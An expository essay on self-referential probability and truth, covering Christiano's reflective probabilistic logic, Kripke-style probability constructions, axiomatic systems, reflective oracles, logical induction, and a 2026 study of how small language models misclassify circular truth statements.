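Soon after the announcement, a reader pointed out that the theorem, as stated in the draft, was trivial. It required the reflection principle only for sentences of the original language, which do not contain the symbol for probability. One could satisfy this requirement by taking a single model and giving each sentence probability 1 if it was true there and 0 if it was false. The symbol could then have the correct values for the original sentences, while its values for self-referential ones would be unconstrained.

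The mistake was a missing prime, the mark that distinguished the extended language from the original. The proof already covered the extended language, where the trivial solution fails. One counterexample is a sentence equivalent to "my probability is less than 0.5". If it has probability 0, the principle gives it probability 1, and if it has probability 1, the principle gives it 0.

The same reader also objected that the theorem does not show that the function P is definable in the language, so the theory may still depend on a metalanguage. The correction does not answer this objection. The language has a symbol for probability, but the claim that this symbol matches P is made from outside the language. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* calls Christiano's principle "outer" because it belongs to a metalanguage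 used to describe P. In this respect the theory does not improve on Kripke's, which also needs a metalanguage to describe its fixed points.

### A number that is none of 0, 1, 2, …

The infinitesimals have a drawback. The sentence G, which is equivalent to P('G') < 1, has probability 1, so "P('G') < 1" does too. Since P(G) is greater than 1 − 1/n for every positive integer n, the reflection principle also gives probability 1 to each of the statements "P('G') > 0", "P('G') > 1/2", "P('G') > 2/3" and so on.

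If P('G') is less than 1, it must fall short of 1 by at least 1/n for some n. The base theory can prove this, so "There is an n such that P('G') ≤ 1 − 1/n" has probability 1. But the function assigns probability 0 to "P('G') ≤ 1 − 1/n" for every particular n.

This violates the Gaifman condition, which says that the probability of "Some number is A" is the limit of the probabilities of "A(0) or A(1) or … or A(n)" as n grows. Here the probability of the existential statement is 1 and the limit is 0, which is the largest possible gap. P therefore puts all of its weight on models that have infinitely large numbers in addition to 0, 1, 2 and so on. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, credits Hannes Leitgeb with noticing the violation, and adds that Leitgeb's own theory of self-referential probability shares it.

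How serious this is depends partly on what P is for. A coherent function that satisfies the Gaifman condition and gets simple calculations right must give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. By Tarski's theorem, no arithmetical formula can define such a function. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses this result against computable theories of inductive reasoning. No program could therefore compute a P that satisfied the condition, with or without self-reference. But Christiano's P was never computable, and the argument from G applies to every function that satisfies the reflection principle, computable or not.

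Theories that use degrees of truth have a similar problem. In Jan Łukasiewicz's logic, a sentence can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1, and the liar has degree ½. *Infinitesimally False* explains that Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Kakutani's generalizes, provides consistent degrees for any finite set of self-referential sentences. But Greg Restall showed in 1994 that the theory fails once it includes "every" and "some". He constructed a sentence whose degree of truth would have to be below 1, but by less than 1/n for every positive integer n, and no real number meets that condition. *Infinitesimally False* proposes adding infinitesimal degrees of truth, but concedes that each resulting theory may be able to express truth only for smaller theories.

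### Kripke's construction applied to probability

Campbell-Moore instead allows probabilities to have gaps and builds them up the way Kripke builds up truth. The construction starts with a set of possible worlds and, at each world, a measure of how probable an agent there considers each set of worlds. Suppose someone draws a ball from an urn with 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls, and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. There are three worlds, one for each colour. In the blue and red worlds, the agent gives probability ½ to each of those two worlds.

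The first stage settles "The ball is blue" at every world. The next makes "The probability that the ball is blue is ½" true at the blue and red worlds, and the one after that makes it true there that this statement itself has probability 1. In general, the rule for "The probability of A is at least r" is:

- true if the worlds where A is already true have a total probability of at least r;
- false if the worlds where A is already false have a total probability of more than 1 − r;
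- otherwise undefined.

Suppose there are three equally probable worlds, and A is true at one, false at another and undefined at the third. Then "The probability of A is at least 0.3" is true, "at least 0.7" is false, and "at least 0.5" is undefined, because it depends on A's value at the third world. Assigning truth values to more sentences never changes a value already assigned, so the operation is monotone and has fixed points. If A is still undefined at the third world when the process ends, its probability is a range from ⅓ to ⅔. The liar sentence's range is from 0 to 1.

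Campbell-Moore then closes off the fixed point to obtain a classical language, but the probabilities remain non-classical. With the Kleene rules, "L or ¬L" is undefined at every world, so the lower limit of its probability is 0, and a logical truth no longer has probability 1. Christiano's coherent functions were meant to avoid this. A variant in Campbell-Moore's later thesis uses supervaluation instead, and resembles theories in which an agent's belief state is a set of probability functions.

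The advantage of the gaps shows in the treatment of introspection, the principle that an agent who gives A a probability of at least r gives probability 1 to the statement that this is so, and likewise when the probability is not at least r. For coherent functions, the sentence "My probability is not at least ½" refutes this principle just as G refuted exact self-knowledge. Campbell-Moore restates it with a truth predicate:

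if "The probability of A is at least r" is true, then that statement has probability 1;
if "The probability of A is not at least r" is true, then that statement has probability 1.

This version holds whenever the agent at each world gives probability 1 to having the measure it actually has. In the closed-off language, it is true that an undefined sentence does not have a probability of at least ½, but T does not apply to this truth, so the principle requires nothing in that case. Christiano weakens introspection by an infinitesimal amount for every sentence, whereas Campbell-Moore keeps it exact but restricts it to statements that the construction has settled.

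The upper and lower limits of the ranges also satisfy a version of the Gaifman condition if the measures on the worlds are countably additive, meaning that the probability of a union of countably many non-overlapping sets is the sum of their probabilities. In the least fixed point, G has the range from 0 to 1, so the theory does not give probability 1 to the existence of an impossible number. For a program, though, this theory is hardly more usable than Christiano's, because its axioms are complete only when the ω-rule is added. That rule infers "Every number is A" from the infinitely many premises A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on.

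### Probability as a system of axioms

One can also leave models aside and ask which axioms a self-applicable probability symbol can consistently obey. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, start from a system called RKf. It contains the usual laws of probability for finitely many alternatives, and a rule that allows one to infer P('A') = 1 from a proof of A. It seems natural to add an iteration principle:

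if P('A') = 1, then "P('A') = 1" also has probability 1.

This makes the system inconsistent. Take a sentence D that is provably equivalent to P('D') ≠ 1.

1. The system proves "If P('D') = 1, then ¬D", so by the rule this conditional has probability 1. Hence if "P('D') = 1" has probability 1, so does ¬D.
2. Suppose P('D') = 1. By the iteration principle, "P('D') = 1" has probability 1, so ¬D does too, and D has probability 0. This contradicts the supposition.
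3. So the system proves P('D') ≠ 1, which is equivalent to D. Having proved D, it can infer P('D') = 1, which contradicts what it has just proved.

The last line applies the rule to a conclusion that depends on the iteration principle, which is allowed only if the principle is an axiom. The result does not settle whether the principle holds for every sentence in some model of RKf without being provable. The argument does not apply to Christiano's reflection principle, because from P(A) = 1 that principle yields only that "P('A') > 1 − 1/n" has probability 1 for each n.

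Cieśliński and colleagues show that one cannot consistently add the corresponding principle for probabilities below 1 either. The converse of the iteration principle, which says that if "P('A') = 1" has probability 1, then so does A, can be added consistently. More surprisingly, no consistent extension of RKf can prove that everything it proves has probability 1, even though the rule guarantees each instance once the system has proved the sentence in question.

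Their other system, RKσ, has the Gaifman condition as an axiom. It is consistent, and everything it proves in pure mathematics is true. But for some formula A, it proves A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, and also proves that A fails for some number. So every model of RKσ contains numbers other than the ordinary 0, 1, 2, …, even though the Gaifman condition is meant to exclude these extra numbers.

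## Checking whether a reasoner can rely on these constructions

### A limit on self-endorsement

Like RKf, Christiano's function P cannot fully endorse itself. It obeys the reflection principle, but it cannot give probability 1 to the general statement of that principle. Written in the language itself, the statement is:

for every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b, if a < P('A') < b, then P('a < P('A') < b') = 1.

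We call this statement R. The argument against R reuses the sentence G, now with two bounds, so that G is equivalent to −1 < P('G') < 1. The lower bound makes no real difference because probabilities are never negative.

1. P(G) = 1 for the same reason as before, so "−1 < P('G') < 1" has probability 1.
2. Suppose that R also has probability 1. Applied to G with the bounds −1 and 1, it gives probability 1 to "P('−1 < P('G') < 1') = 1".
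3. The sentence inside the inner quotation marks is equivalent to G. So "P('G') = 1" has probability 1 as well, which contradicts line 1.

Line 3 assumes that the symbol P, like the function P, gives equivalent sentences the same probability. G is then false in every model where R is true, so R has probability 0 because G has probability 1. Christiano acknowledged in the discussion of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that the general statement is true of P and that P gives it probability 0.

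A program that reasoned with P could therefore be certain of any one of its probabilities to within any margin, and also certain that the reflection principle does not always hold. Weaver's machine was better off, since it merely couldn't prove the generalization. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* reports that Christiano and co-workers knew they could weaken the principle further, but didn't know whether any useful version could be both true of P and endorsed by P.

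Kripke's theory runs into similar trouble when logicians formalize it in classical logic. The best-known such system, KF, describes the fixed points from outside. It proves "L or ¬L", although no consistent Kleene fixed point contains that sentence. Global reflection, a desirable addition to KF, is the single statement that all of KF's theorems are true. Fischer, Nicolai and Horsten (2017), in *Iterated Reflection over Full Disquotational Truth*, show that adding it rules out every consistent fixed point.

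Their argument starts from the equivalence of L and ¬T('L'). By classical logic, KF proves that either L and ¬T('L') both hold, or ¬L and T('L') both hold. By global reflection, this disjunction is true, and in KF a true disjunction has a true disjunct. If the first disjunct is true, L and ¬T('L') are both true, and the truth of ¬T('L') implies the truth of ¬L. If the second is true, ¬L and T('L') are both true, and the truth of T('L') implies the truth of L. In either case, T applies to both L and ¬L.

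The problem comes from combining classical logic with Kripke's T. KF has theorems that its own truth predicate does not apply to, a mismatch like the one in the closed-off language. Global reflection turns this mismatch into a contradiction inside the extension of T. Uniform reflection, a weaker form, is stated without T. It has a separate instance for each formula A(x), which says that for every number n, if the system proves A(n), then A(n). It is compatible with all the consistent fixed points.

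Fischer and colleagues avoid the problem by giving up classical logic. In the weaker logic they use, "L or ¬L" is not a theorem, A and T('A') can be inferred from each other, and the two forms of reflection coincide. They begin with a very weak theory of truth and add reflection in rounds. Two rounds recover all the principles of PKF, the standard non-classical counterpart of KF, and further rounds reach the strength of KF. But each round produces a new system with reflection for the one before it, like the series S₀, S₁, S₂ described earlier. A program that used this series would still have to give its successor a weaker system than its own.

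When Yudkowsky announced the 2013 result, he did not present it as a solution to the Löbian obstacle. He said that researchers still needed a version of the theory that a program could compute and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it. MIRI described the framework more hopefully as "expressive enough for use in reflective reasoning".

### An agent that takes 5 instead of 9

A reader of the announcement gave an example in which an agent with a reflective P chooses badly. In it, W is equivalent to P('W') < 0.1, so W has probability 0.1. The agent can take a guaranteed 5 or a bet that pays 10 if W is false and nothing if W is true. The bet's expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

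Suppose the agent calculates its expected payoff given that it takes the bet and given that it takes the sure 5, then picks the option with the higher figure. Some coherent functions P that obey the reflection principle assign probability 1 to the agent taking the 5. Within the language, the probability that it takes the bet is then infinitesimal, and so is the probability that it takes the bet and W is true. To find the probability of W given the bet, the agent divides the second infinitesimal by the first, and the reflection principle does not constrain the result. If the result is above 0.5, the agent calculates that the bet is worth less than 5 and takes the sure 5, the choice to which P assigned probability 1.

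Coherence and reflection are therefore not enough to determine which P an agent should use. Another commenter, who had run into similar problems, doubted that one could simply impose stronger conditions on P. If P had to satisfy the reflection principle even on the supposition that the agent takes an action it in fact rejects, that action would still be worse, so the agent would not have taken it, contradicting the supposition.

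The same commenter suggested that the agent instead calculate each action's payoff directly, without supposing that it has chosen that action. Several such agents in a game would play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

### Reflective oracles

Agents of this kind appear in Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), *Reflective Oracles*, which moves the idea of probabilistic reflection from sentences to programs. An oracle, in computability theory, is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it could not compute. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the same oracle. Given a program M and a rational number p, it answers as follows:

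- 1 if the probability that M outputs 1 is greater than p;
- 0 if that probability is less than p;
- either, at random if need be, if the probability is exactly p.

These rules apply to programs that are certain to halt with output 0 or 1.

The liar becomes a program that asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 exceeds ½, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong, because the program would always output 0 if the answer were 1, and always output 1 if the answer were 0. The oracle must therefore answer 1 exactly half of the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability ½, and at ½ the rules allow a random answer. The probability ½ is the fixed point of the operation that turns x into 1 − x.

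An agent can use such an oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, the agent describes a program that simulates the world under each action, subtracts the payoff of action 0 from that of action 1, adds 1, halves the result and outputs 1 with that probability. The program outputs 1 with probability above ½ exactly when action 1 has the higher expected payoff. So the agent asks the oracle whether the probability exceeds ½, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. This avoids the error of the agent with the sure 5, which divided by the probability of an action it did not take.

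The simulated world may contain other agents of the same kind. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Two deterministic programs cannot both predict each other, because whichever one was about to lose would switch. If they share a reflective oracle, each consults it and chooses heads half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of an ordinary finite game corresponds to some reflective oracle.

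*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to solve a problem that game theorists posed in 1993. A player who starts with beliefs about the other players' strategies will learn to predict them if those beliefs give some probability to the strategies the others actually use. But the others are also responding to their beliefs about the player, so the problem is to find a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class. Previously, only small classes were known to meet this condition. The strategies that programs can compute with a reflective oracle form a large class that does, and it includes every computable strategy. Players who draw on this class come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, and with a suitable learning method they do so even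 when they do not know the rules in advance.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies reflective oracles to agents that predict their own actions as well as everything else. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But two identical copies of this agent can each reason that the other will choose as it does, and both cooperate. The 2015 agents would defect, because they calculate the effect of each action while holding the other player's behavior fixed.

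A reflective oracle concerns what programs output, so it cannot replace a truth predicate that also covers statements about all numbers. No program can compute the oracle's answers exactly. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge on the right values, but nobody can tell at any stage how close the latest guess is. These results also require the players to consult the same oracle, and so to agree in advance on one of many possible fixed points.

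### Logical inductors

Christiano's P is not computable, because it gives every theorem of PA a probability above ½ and the negation of every theorem a probability below ½, and no program that always halts can separate the two sets. But a program can assign provisional probabilities and revise them as it proves more theorems. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), written by researchers at MIRI, describes such an algorithm.

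"Logical Induction" treats a probability as a market price. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents is a probability of 0.7. An algorithm sets new prices each day while a slower process supplies theorems. The algorithm counts as a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a program can generate in a reasonable time (polynomial time) can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

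A liar sentence can be written for each day n: "The price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents." If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the sentence would be true, so traders would buy shares and push the price up. If it were clearly above, the sentence would be false, so they would sell. As n grows, the price converges to 80 cents. Eventually it is so close that no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 cents it will fall on, and from the information traders have, it looks 80% likely to fall below.

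Each day, the algorithm looks for prices at which the traders' reactions would earn them almost nothing. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the market's rules require every trade to vary continuously with the price. A trader cannot, for example, switch abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents. A program can find a solution because only finitely many sentences matter on a given day and an approximate solution is good enough.

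Logical inductors also learn about their own prices. If a sentence's price lies between two bounds by at least a small margin, the price of the statement that it lies between them approaches 1. If the sentence's price lies clearly outside the bounds, the price of that statement approaches 0. This resembles the probabilistic reflection principle, except that the error is an ordinary one that shrinks over time, whereas Christiano's is infinitesimal.

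Their self-trust theorem comes nearer to what a self-modifying program needs. Roughly, conditional on later giving a sentence a probability above 0.95, a logical inductor already gives it a probability of at least about 0.95. The theorem allows for liar sentences by blurring the threshold slightly. Take a sentence that says its own probability on a certain future day will be below 0.5. If the inductor conditions on that probability being exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, and the inductor gives it a probability near 0. If it conditions only on that probability being extremely close to 0.5, it gives the sentence a probability of about 0.5.

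The inductor does not get a general guarantee of soundness either. An inductor based on PA becomes confident that PA has no proof of a contradiction up to any length it can compute, however large. But the probability it assigns to "PA is consistent" stays strictly between 0 and 1 forever, because PA can neither prove nor refute that sentence.

The inductor is not guaranteed to be reliable at any particular time. The theorems concern long sequences of sentences and give poor bounds on how soon the good behavior begins. On day 17, an inductor might still give "A and B" a probability of 0.12 and B alone a probability of 0.01. A theorem about the long run gives no assurance to a program that has to decide today whether to run a particular successor. The algorithm also does not make decisions, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical".

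Fallenstein and Taylor worked at MIRI when they introduced reflective oracles, and MIRI published the work on logical induction a year later. The two 2025 papers came from other institutions. Wyeth was at the University of Waterloo, Taylor had moved to Median Group, and most of Meulemans's co-authors worked at Google.

### Language models and circular statements

Kripke distinguished ungrounded sentences from paradoxical ones. Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, tested whether language models confuse the two. The test items are small systems of statements about each other's truth, such as:

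- A: "B is true."
- B: "C is false."
- C: "A is false and B is true."

If every value starts as undefined, the Kleene rules leave A, B and C undefined, because each statement's value depends on another's. Only one assignment of true and false is consistent, with A and B true and C false, and one can find it by checking all eight combinations. The statements are therefore ungrounded but not paradoxical.

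The main test used 56 circular systems of four to six statements, each system with exactly one consistent assignment. The models had to classify one statement in each system as true, false, underdetermined (both values are possible) or inconsistent (no assignment works), so "inconsistent" was always wrong. Each system had two twins with the same solution. In the grounded twin, Bae replaced the references that closed a circle with the words "the constant TRUE" or "the constant FALSE", so the Kleene rules settled every statement in a few rounds. The constraint twin expressed the same conditions as a logical formula about bits, without mentioning truth.

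The four open models tested were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.2-11B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-VL-8B. On average, they answered "inconsistent" 31.0 percentage points more often for the circular systems than for the grounded twins, and 36.4 points more often than for the constraint twins. Difficulty alone does not explain this difference, because the constraint twins were the hardest, with 18% correct answers, compared with 32% for the circular systems and 72% for the grounded twins.

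The difference between circular systems and their grounded twins was 57.1 points for Gemma, 43.8 for the larger Llama, and 11.6 for each of the other two models, though it was not statistically significant for the smaller Llama. Restating a problem as constraints did not remove the difficulty either. When a system had no solution, the models recognized this 64% of the time in the circular version but only 16% in the constraint version.

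In these systems, every circular item was also ungrounded, so the main test cannot show whether circularity or ungroundedness misled the models. A smaller test in ordinary English compared grounded and ungrounded sentences that all referred to themselves. The models called the ungrounded ones inconsistent 23.4 points more often. Most of this difference came from sentences such as "Both are the case: this very sentence is true; this very sentence is false". That sentence can consistently be false, but its content is a contradiction, which may have misled the models regardless of grounding. Sentences of the form "At least one is the case", which resemble Kripke's sentence (12), showed a much smaller difference, and only in the smaller Llama.

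Bae also looked for the correct answer in the models' internal activity. The study used statements about simple sums, such as "the sum of 35 and 34 equals 70", to find a direction in each model's activity that separated true statements from false ones. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, activity along this direction predicted the correct answer better than chance for the grounded twins but not for the circular systems.

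Three other predictions failed. In the pooled results, the models' later layers did not revise their internal state more for circular systems, and attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of a text, was not more widely spread. Bae also expected the constraint twins to resemble the grounded twins internally, but their answers were as hard to read as those of the circular systems. A hard-to-read answer is therefore not enough to make a model report a contradiction.

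The experiment uses Kripke's least fixed point to sort the problems, but does not assume that the models evaluate sentences his way. They might rely on a cruder association between circular talk of truth and paradox. The four models are also small by 2026 standards and do not represent frontier models. Qwen, the most accurate of them, had one of the two smallest effects, so the size of the error in these models is a poor guide to its size in stronger ones.
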